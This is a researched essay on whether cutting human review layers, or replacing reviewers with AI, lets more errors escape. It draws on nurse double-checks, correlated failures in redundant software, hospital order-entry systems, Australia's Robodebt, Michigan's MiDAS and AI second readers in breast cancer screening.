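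Nurses can miss an error even when they check the step where it occurred. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have stopped at the double check but that reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and approved it.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 publications on why nurses skip or weaken the check. The reasons include interruptions, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague, and junior nurses' reluctance to challenge senior ones, which resembles first officers' reluctance to challenge captains. Most of these are problems of time and staffing, so a hospital could in principle fix them. But a company that counts its sign-offs as protection would need to check whether its reviewers work under better conditions.

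### The executives' case for fewer layers

Executives who cut layers mostly talk about speed. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs late in 2025 to "remove organizational layers", according to Fortune (2026). Months earlier its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained of well-intentioned managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", though some of their changes presumably corrected errors.

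Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and the investor Roelof Botha make the argument in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They write that a leader can manage only about three to eight people, so large organizations need layers to pass information along, and each layer slows it down. Because Block works remotely and records its decisions, plans and problems, they argue, AI can maintain an up-to-date picture of the whole company, and employees can consult it instead of waiting for a manager. People would still make ethical decisions and handle novel or high-stakes situations.

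Distortion would matter more for catching errors than the delay Dorsey and Botha complain of. A manager who condenses five reports into one page may leave out the figure that was wrong, whereas an AI can read all five. But the AI can read only what people have written down, so it would miss the clerk's phone call.

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare makes the stronger claim that AI checks better than humans do. He calls it "tireless, independent, efficient and available" in an op-ed that Angelo (2026) quotes in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*. Cloudflare's internal auditors used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter. According to HR Reporter's *'Who did I decide to replace with AI?'*, Prince says the company is moving to AI systems that audit every business risk continuously.

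An AI that checks every transaction could easily catch more errors than skilled auditors who check only a few. Suppose that auditors examine a random 5% of transactions and catch 90% of the errors in them, while an AI examines all of them and catches 40%. The auditors catch only 4.5% of all errors, compared with the AI's 40%, even though they are far better at recognizing an error in a transaction they examine. Real auditors choose which transactions to examine, so they would do better than this if they chose well. An AI also wouldn't stay quiet about an error out of fear of a superior, unless its training had made it deferential.

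In his op-ed, Prince argues for the cuts but doesn't measure what the AI catches. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* points out that the company has published no hard evidence that AI took over the work of the more than 1,100 people it dismissed. Cloudflare also had other reasons to reduce its payroll, since it had increased its staff by 40% in two years and made an operating loss of $62 million in the quarter before the cuts.

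### Whether the hospital counts contradict this

Nurses in the two Boston hospitals intercepted 42% of physicians' ordering errors. Double checks in Australia made no measurable difference, but the nurses there were doing a different task. A Boston nurse had to act on the order she received, so a strange dose interfered with her own work. The second nurse in a primed check already knows her colleague's answer and only has to agree with it. The Boston figures fit this explanation, since colleagues stopped almost no errors at the bedside, where no one had a later task that depended on the dose being right.

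The contrast with the cockpit arises partly because the studies counted different errors. The Boston count left out errors that couldn't have harmed anyone, while the cockpit observers recorded every error, including late callouts. Crews caught slightly more than half of wrongly set systems, which are closer to a wrong dose. That is close to the 48% of ordering errors that Boston staff intercepted.

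Rank does not easily explain the difference between the Boston nurses and the first officers, because the nurses were also correcting people above them, the physicians. The nurses may have had more time. A written order can wait while a nurse phones to ask about it, but a first officer may have only seconds to contradict the captain. If time is the reason, companies that use AI to speed up every handover could make their staff less likely to challenge a superior's mistake.

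People can also catch errors while largely ignoring the formal check. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff gave a drug in a setting that contained **seeded errors**, known errors that researchers plant to measure how often people catch them. Participants found or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 hazards, but carried out a median of only 1 of the 7 items in the double check. (They were probably more alert than usual, given the name of the exercise.)

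So a company may lose little error-catching by removing a reviewer who only confirms someone else's decision, and much more by removing a person who has to use the result. The forwarding clerk falls in between, because she has to read the invoice but her own task doesn't depend on the amount being right.

Voluntary checks may have a different effect from required ones. Australian nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and did so for 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the doses they double-checked (odds ratio 0.71, range 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a specific doubt, and her colleague takes it seriously. But the ranges for voluntary and required checks overlap so much that the difference between them could be due to chance.

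The nurses who chose to check also differed in other ways. According to Zhao and colleagues, they more often had less than two years' experience, were not multitasking, and were giving drugs by injection or another non-oral route. Not multitasking probably prevents errors by itself, while inexperience and injections probably cause more of them, so it isn't clear which way these differences bias the result. Westbrook and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for such factors, but a model can't adjust for doubts that nurses didn't record.

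## The view that independence matters more than the number of checks

Landau's calculation that a few mediocre checks stop almost every error holds only for **independent checks**, meaning checks whose misses are unrelated. Engineers who design aircraft and railway signals have worried about this condition for decades. They hold that a second check adds protection to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first, whether each check is a person or a machine.

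Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs control the signals. The lights turn red if the programs disagree, but they may stay green if both programs make the same mistake. The engineers worry about the **shared miss**, an error that several checks all fail to catch because they have the same weakness or because the same cases are hard for all of them.

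### What correlation does to two checks

Suppose one check would miss a share p of all errors and another would miss a share q. The correlation r measures how closely their misses go together. It is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. Then:

share of errors that both miss = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, the share that gets past both is 4% + 16% × r, where r is the correlation between their misses. When the checks are independent, r is 0 and 4% of errors get through. At r = 0.5, 12% get through, and at r = 1, 20% do, as many as with a single check. At r = −0.25, none get through, because each check catches everything the other misses.

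A company that picks reviewers by their individual catch rates can therefore pick the wrong one. Suppose its current reviewer misses 20% of errors. Adding a second reviewer who also misses 20%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, reduces the share of errors missed by both to 12%. Adding a weaker reviewer who misses 50%, but independently of the first, reduces it to 10%.

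The formula also explains the wide range in the invoice example, where removing the clerk let 14 to 29 errors escape. The low end corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the clerk's and the reviewer's misses. At the high end, the correlation is about −0.6, which means the two tend to miss different errors, so removing the clerk does the most harm.

### Why checkers who never meet miss the same errors

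Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that people's mistakes are generally not independent, even when those people never talk to each other. Their model covers programs that different people write separately to the same specification. Each input has a difficulty, which is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it.

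An input's difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Across all inputs, a randomly chosen program therefore fails at a rate equal to the average difficulty. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared, which averages to the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. If the programs failed independently, they would both fail at a rate equal to the square of the average alone, so their failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

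The same mathematics applies to people who check invoices. Suppose each checker misses 10% of the errors in the easy nine-tenths of cases and 90% of those in the hard tenth. (A hard case might be a bill that overstates the hours worked, with paperwork that all agrees.) Each checker then misses 18% on average, and independence predicts that two of them would both miss 3.2%. In fact they both miss 9%:

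0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. Three of them miss 7.4% of errors, and ten still miss 3.5%, a larger share than two independent checkers would miss.

A second checker helps much more if they find different cases hard than if they find the same ones hard. If the second checker has the same miss rates as the first but finds a different tenth of the cases hard, the two together miss only 2.6%, which is less than they would miss if their misses were independent.

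Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could capture all this, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input. In the invoice example, a company would measure a correlation of 0 on the easy cases alone and 0.39 on the full mix.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million.

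Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers had analyzed all involved both universities. One concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 tests for this reason, and another failed 37 of the same tests. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

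The figure of 1,255 somewhat overstates the danger, because two programs that fail the same test may give different wrong answers, and comparing them would still reveal a problem. The experiment also covered only one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the multi-version method criticized the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the critics misdescribed the experiment.

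The main result also held when AI agents wrote the programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 such programs, all written to the same specification, and found 429 joint failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, so the gain would be smaller for a company that had already removed such programs.

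### A reviewer who has already seen the answer

Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, but a reviewer in an office can usually see what the previous person decided. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives a way to estimate how much this matters. It defines five levels of dependence between two human actions, each with an equation for the chance that the second action fails if the first one did. In these equations, k is the second action's usual failure rate. The last two columns of the table apply the equations to two checks that each miss 20% of errors.

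| Dependence | Chance of missing what the first check missed | With k = 20% | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

For two checks with equal miss rates, these levels are the same as correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1.

The handbook illustrates the levels of dependence with a man who checks his own tax return. If he immediately adds up a column again in the same order, dependence is high. If he adds it from the bottom up, dependence is low but not zero, because he may misread a 3 that looks like an 8 both times. If he starts over a day later, his arithmetic is essentially independent, but if he misread an ambiguous instruction the first time, he will probably misread it again.

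A reviewer who has seen a colleague's answer is likely to follow the reasoning that led to it, like the man who adds in the same order. The Australian nurses' primed checks had the same weakness. If seeing the answer makes the reviewer's dependence high, she misses 60% of the errors her colleague missed, and 12% of all errors get past both of them. If she works from the original documents without seeing the answer, and her dependence drops to low, 4.8% get past the same two people, less than half as many.

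Dependence matters even more when the checks are good. If two checks are independent and each misses only 1% of errors, 1 in 10,000 errors will get past both. With high dependence, about 1 in 200 will, or fifty times as many.

These percentages are informed guesses. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of their handbook rested on their own judgment. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values have no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, they got values between 20% and 100% of the way from zero to complete dependence. But each value rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed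 both, so the results provide little evidence about one person checking another.

### A person with an AI, or one model at every step

According to the handbook, dependence between people rises the more similar they are in status, training and responsibilities. Swain and Guttmann's reasoning suggests that an AI may be a better partner for a human reviewer than another human with the same training, although they weren't writing about AI. The AI has steadier attention and the person has local knowledge, so they may well find different cases hard. If their hard cases are as different as in the example above, together they miss 2.6% of errors, compared with 9% for two similar people.

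If people and AI miss different errors, a company could replace one of its two reviewers with an AI and catch more errors with fewer people, even if the AI were no better than the reviewer it replaced. Whether they do has to be measured, and cancer screening is a good test because both can read the same mammograms.

AI and human checks probably won't be fully independent. AI models learn largely from what people have written, so they may have picked up some of the same misconceptions. Some errors are also hard for any checker to catch, such as the overstated bill with consistent paperwork, because the documents don't contain the evidence that would expose them. And if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict before making her own, it primes her, so her check is no longer independent.

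The same argument counts against using one model at every step. If a model misreads an invoice while preparing an entry, it may well accept the misreading when it reviews that entry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting among AI-written programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Most of the models tested were small or old by late 2026, so these figures may not hold for the best current ones.

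A company may also make its checks more alike while trying to improve them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyzes this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Training the human reviewers and the AI on the same list of past mistakes could have a similar effect.

### Whether a company can measure independence and afford it

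Independence is of little use as a goal if nobody can tell whether they have it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software on which lives depend, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak. Experiments fall short because joint failures are so rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million cases on average, so you would need several hundred million tests to see even a few joint failures.

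Office checks miss far more errors than that, which makes their independence much easier to measure. Suppose a company plants 200 seeded errors and has two reviewers examine all of them separately, and each misses 40. Independence predicts about 8 shared misses, while a correlation of 0.5 predicts 24. If the company finds 24, Yang and Park's formula for the degree of dependence gives:

(24 − 40 × 0.2) / (40 × 0.8) = 16 / 32 = 0.5

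This test only covers errors that somebody thinks to plant. If nobody in the company has thought of the hard cases, the reviewers will look more independent than they are. The overlap between the real errors that two reviewers catch provides another estimate, but it also leaves out those cases, since neither reviewer catches them.

The extra time and expense of independent checks is a harder objection to answer. Knight and Leveson's programmers spent an average of about 48 hours each on their versions, so a second version would take roughly another 48 hours. According to Nogueira and colleagues, the expense and the disappointing gains in reliability have confined the method to a few safety-critical uses. A reviewer who works from the original documents also takes longer than one who glances at a finished entry.

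AI weakens this objection, because it can produce a second program, or a second reading of an invoice, at low cost. A company can also save full duplication for the work where an error would do the most damage, which Knight and Leveson thought was the most likely use of the method. Some ways of making checks more independent take almost no extra work. Adding a column from the bottom up takes no longer than from the top down, and a payment system could ask the reviewer to type in the amount from the invoice before it displays the preparer's figure.

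Knight and Leveson also noted that hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent them. A company could do the same by listing what its checks have in common, such as an AI model, training or supplier records, and deciding which of these it would be practical to change.

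## What happened when earlier computer systems removed people from the chain

Organizations were replacing intermediaries with software long before AI agents existed. Three cases come closest to testing whether more errors escape when people leave the chain: hospitals where doctors began typing their own drug orders, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, and MiDAS, the system Michigan used to find unemployment fraud. None is a clean test, because each organization changed several things at once. These changes can let more errors escape in three ways, and their effects multiply, as in the formula for escaped errors. Greater speed raises the number of cases processed, a bad rule raises the share that the system gets wrong, and losing human checks raises the share of those errors that nobody stops.

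### Doctors who type their own drug orders

When doctors wrote drug orders on paper, a clerk or nurse typically copied each one before it reached the pharmacy. With computerized order entry, the doctor types the order and it goes straight to the pharmacy and the nurse's medication list. This removes the copying errors that worried Leape and colleagues, but it also removes a person who read the order while copying it and might have questioned it.

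In *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), Ash, Berg and Coiera warned that hospital software seemed to cause errors, which all three had seen in separate studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. Some errors arose when people entered or looked up information. Others arose in communication and coordination, because the software only delivered orders, while staff had also used them as an occasion to talk. The evidence was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often these errors happened.

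In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied a 750-bed teaching hospital that had used one such system since 1997. They interviewed and shadowed staff, surveyed 261 junior doctors, and identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

One of them involved antibiotics that needed a specialist's approval, which usually lasted three days. On the second day, a reminder sticker went on the patient's paper chart, but the doctors now worked mainly from the electronic chart and missed the stickers. In the survey, 83% had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics in the previous three months.

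The system also showed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order. Doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists, which is the shirking that Sagan described.

Pharmacists at this hospital still reviewed every order, however, and rejected about 4%. Koppel and colleagues asked about risks of error rather than counting errors, and they didn't compare the system with paper orders, so their study doesn't show whether more errors went uncaught than before.

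### More deaths at one children's hospital

The most alarming result came from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which introduced computerized order entry throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) is a retrospective study of 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred there. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. The researchers adjusted for other factors that affect a child's risk, such as shock or coma, and found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

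Lost checks probably explain little of this increase. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) notes that the same hospital had reported fewer injuries from drugs after the change. The main problem seems to have been delay. Doctors could no longer enter orders before a child arrived, and an order that had taken seconds to write by hand could take minutes to enter. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order for a child in intensive care might need 10 to 20 clicks. Nurses, who had been able to get drugs right away from a machine near the bedside, now had to wait for the order to go through the system.

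Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* that, besides changing its software, the hospital had moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, changed staff roles, and put more distance between doctors and nurses while doctors were writing orders. That distance may well have removed some informal checks, but nobody measured them. The five months after the change also ran from about November to March, while the earlier period covered a full year, so a bad winter could explain part of the increase if the adjustments didn't fully account for it.

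Another children's hospital installed the same software and saw no change in intensive-care deaths over the next 13 months. According to *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006), the hospital's leaders had first worked with the Pittsburgh hospital to find out what had gone wrong there. To reduce delays, they prepared standard sets of orders and let staff get emergency drugs outside the system. They also told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face, which protected the conversations in which people catch each other's mistakes.

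Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford reported a 20% fall in its death rate over 18 months, though the uncertainty range was 0.8% to 40%. Its *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) acknowledges that other improvements in care may have contributed. The hospital had also learned from earlier installations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*.

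### Prescribing errors fell, and staff noticed more of them

Death rates are a crude measure of escaped errors because most prescribing errors don't kill anyone. The best direct evidence comes from *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022). At an Australian children's hospital, eight groups of wards switched from paper to computer in random order, so the researchers could compare wards that had switched with wards that hadn't yet. They reviewed 35,260 drug orders, including a sample from a year later, and looked for signs that staff had noticed the errors. The last column below combines their figures.

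| Period | Errors per 100 orders | Share staff noticed | Unnoticed errors per 100 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | 14.5 | 9.3% | 13.2 |
| First 70 days on the computer | 17.6 | 15.4% | 14.9 |
| One year later | 11.7 | 17.3% | 9.7 |

If order entry had stripped out human checks, the share of errors that staff noticed should have fallen. It nearly doubled instead. Typed orders may be easier to check than handwriting. But a computer may also preserve evidence of a correction that would have left no trace on paper, so the real increase could be smaller. (The shares are all far below Boston's, partly because this study also counted harmless errors.)

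The transition was still risky. After adjustment, the overall error rate hardly changed in the first 70 days, but potentially harmful errors rose by 62%. A year later, total errors were 36% below the rate under the paper system, while potentially harmful errors had only returned to about their original rate. A hospital that judged the system by its total error count would have overestimated its safety.

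One type of error, prescribing the same treatment twice, was still about 48% more common than on paper after a year. Duplicate treatments also rose in a Paris surgery unit, from 7 in 1,593 prescriptions to 25 in 1,388. A person who copies each new order onto a single sheet sees the old ones too, but at the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, a doctor might have needed 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. Poor software design alone could have caused the duplicates, but they are the errors you would expect to increase when nobody looks at the whole list.

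The Paris unit otherwise had very good results. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues, 2015) reports that prescribing errors fell from 30.1% of prescriptions to 2.4%. However, about nine-tenths of the original errors were unclear or incomplete orders, and the new software required doctors to fill in the missing details. The hospital had also started having a pharmacist check every order, so it had added a human layer rather than removed one.

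Human checks also mattered in a London intensive care unit. Shulman, Singer and colleagues found in *Medication errors* (2005) that errors fell from 6.7% of prescriptions to 4.8% after the unit introduced computerized order entry. But the three most dangerous errors all happened after the change. In one, a doctor using drop-down menus ordered 7 mg of diamorphine (medical heroin) per kilogram of body weight instead of 7 mg in total, which could have meant 70 times the intended dose. A pharmacist or nurse stopped all three errors in time.

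These results are fairly typical. Of 15 studies of children's prescriptions that *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* reviewed, nine found significantly fewer medication errors with electronic prescribing, four found a decrease that could have been due to chance, and two found a small increase that could also have been due to chance. For the most part, then, hospitals made fewer errors after removing the copying step, but they kept the pharmacist and the bedside nurse.

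### What Robodebt stopped checking

Australia's welfare department removed a more important check. For years it had compared the income people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers investigated the roughly 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

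Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. The Royal Commission into the scheme listed five departures from earlier practice, in a passage that the lobby group Self-Employed Australia reprints. Most importantly, the department now treated the tax data as its main evidence of people's earnings, and could demand repayment even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the figures. It also left recipients to find the evidence that officers used to collect, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

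If they couldn't, the department used income averaging. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half. The tax office recorded A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the person seemed to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, though they had earned nothing then. Anyone who looked at the payslips would have seen the problem.

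Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts. After several class actions, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its head, Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme had no proper legal basis. She was dismayed by the "dishonesty and collusion" that had hidden this (quoted in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report*, 2023).

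People inside the department had noticed problems before the scheme started. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in its compliance branch, objected that nobody had tested the proposal, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Other public servants told the Commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some had resigned. Hoque and his co-authors hope middle managers will respond to harmful policies in this way, but here it did not stop the scheme. More layers of staff would have helped only if their superiors had listened.

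### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar change in October 2013, when it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, around the same time. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

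The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, described a rule much like Australia's. The system spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period, so someone who lost a job halfway through seemed to have been hiding earnings. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits.

Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed an initial 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Robert Charette reported the results of a larger review in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2018). The computer had made 40,195 fraud findings by itself, and 85% of them were wrong. A person had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

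The two error rates allow a rough estimate of what the missing people would have caught. About 6,000 of the computer's own findings were right and 34,200 were wrong. If staff had reviewed all of these cases, kept the correct findings, and thrown out enough of the false ones to bring the error rate down to 44%, about 4,700 wrong findings would have remained. Staff would have prevented some 29,000 false accusations, or two-thirds of the roughly 44,000 that the agency made with and without human involvement.

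That probably gives the staff too much credit, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. A process in which 44% of fraud findings are wrong is still terrible. The remaining staff worked from the same flags and questionnaires, and often agreed with them.

### How far the lost checks explain the harm

| Case | The rule or software | Human checks lost | Speed and volume |
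| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital order entry | Confusing screens led to new kinds of error | Copying by clerks and nurses, and some conversation | Slower orders in Pittsburgh |
| Robodebt | Averaged income counted as proof of a debt | Officers' inquiries to recipients and employers | About 20,000 reviews a year before, and several times as many afterwards |
| MiDAS | A mismatch or an unanswered letter could count as fraud | A staff decision before each finding | More than 60,000 findings in 22 months |

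In the two government cases, the lost checks and the bad rule each explain a large part of the harm, which can't be divided between them because each multiplied the effect of the other. Australia would have needed few officers to catch mistakes if its rule had been accurate, and officers who called employers would have caught most of the false debts even under the bad rule. In the scheme's first version, staff still processed cases by hand, but they too could raise debts from averaged income. Keeping people in the process therefore did little good when they were instructed to accept the figure they should have been checking.

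Handling more cases also made the bad rule less accurate. The people who wrongly paid numbered 381,000, or about 88,000 a year, which is more than four times the number of files that officers used to review in a year. Officers had started with the most suspicious cases. A system that also handles much weaker cases will make more false accusations per case, even if its rule stays the same. The shortage of officers had frustrated a government that wanted savings, but it had also limited how many people a mistake could affect.

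In the hospitals, by contrast, the lost checks explain little of the measured harm, and total prescribing errors usually fell. This bears on the view that intermediate staff catch many errors without being asked, because order entry is the only one of the three cases that mainly removed informal checks. Robodebt and MiDAS removed formal checks by people whose job was to find out whether a debt or an accusation was justified. Those two cases are also famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automating government clerks' work does harm.

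All these systems also followed fixed rules, unlike current AI. An averaging formula can't check whether somebody lost a job in June. A modern AI agent could read the payslips, spot the gap in employment and write to the employer, whether it had 20,000 cases or 400,000. It could restore the check that Australia removed because officers' time was expensive. But if the department told the agent to treat averaged income as proof, the agent might well produce the same debts and write more persuasive letters about them.

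Fixed rules at least make the same mistake every time. Once Australia accepted that averaging was wrong, it could search its records for debts calculated that way and refund them. If an AI misjudges one case because a payslip is ambiguous and another because it misread an email, no single search will find everyone affected.

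## Replacing the second reader of mammograms with AI

Breast cancer screening allows a cleaner test than those earlier computer systems did. Many European programs have two people examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so researchers can replace one of them with AI and leave the rest of the process unchanged. They can also find out which readings were right, because a biopsy shows whether a suspected cancer is real, and many missed cancers later cause symptoms or show up at the next screening.

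### How double reading works

In the UK, according to *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025), a first reader examines a woman's mammogram and decides whether to recall her for more tests. A **second reader** then examines the same images and makes a separate judgment. If neither wants to recall her, nothing more happens until her next screening. If they disagree, the case goes to **arbitration**, which decides whether to recall her. If both want to recall her, some centers recall her immediately and others send the case to arbitration anyway.

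The second reading is a formal check on the first, but it often isn't independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covered five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and four of them let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm does the same, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Seeing that decision can influence the second reader, but it can't influence an AI that sees only the images.

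AI can fill several roles in this process. It can act as the second reader, giving one of the two judgments. It can do triage, scoring each mammogram's risk to determine how many people read it. It can also mark suspicious areas for the usual readers, or act as a third reader in addition to two people.

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found that programs with AI detected about as many cancers as those without. Using AI for triage reduced recalls by 11% and first-stage reading by 44% to 70%. When AI was the second reader, detection was also similar, but the effect on recalls varied widely, and the researchers warn that the work may move to arbitration. Most of the studies were simulations on old mammograms, in which no arbitrator had to decide whether to believe the AI.

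### The largest randomized trial

The Swedish trial MASAI used AI both to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram and to mark the images for them. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the image.

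*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers detected at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% for double reading. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

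The escaped errors here are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance because the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The two groups were almost the same size, so their counts are comparable. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and double reading found 262, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast*. That is 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may well help the women, but the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from these extra cancers and only partly from the drop in interval cancers.

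At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and Gommers said that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals. The AI both sorted the cases and marked the images, so we can't tell from the results how much each of these helped. An office that copied MASAI would have an AI rate the risk of each invoice, then send most invoices to one reviewer and the riskiest to two. This differs from having an AI vote in place of one of two reviewers.

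### One radiologist plus AI

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested replacing the second reader with AI at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's decisions. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three had read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

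| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Only the AI flagged 19 of the 269 cancers, and only the second radiologist flagged 8. Replacing the second radiologist would therefore have gained 19 cancers and lost 8. The AI alone came within four cancers of the two radiologists and led to about half as many recalls, which supports the view that a second human layer adds less than you might think. (Two radiologists still discussed everything the AI flagged.)

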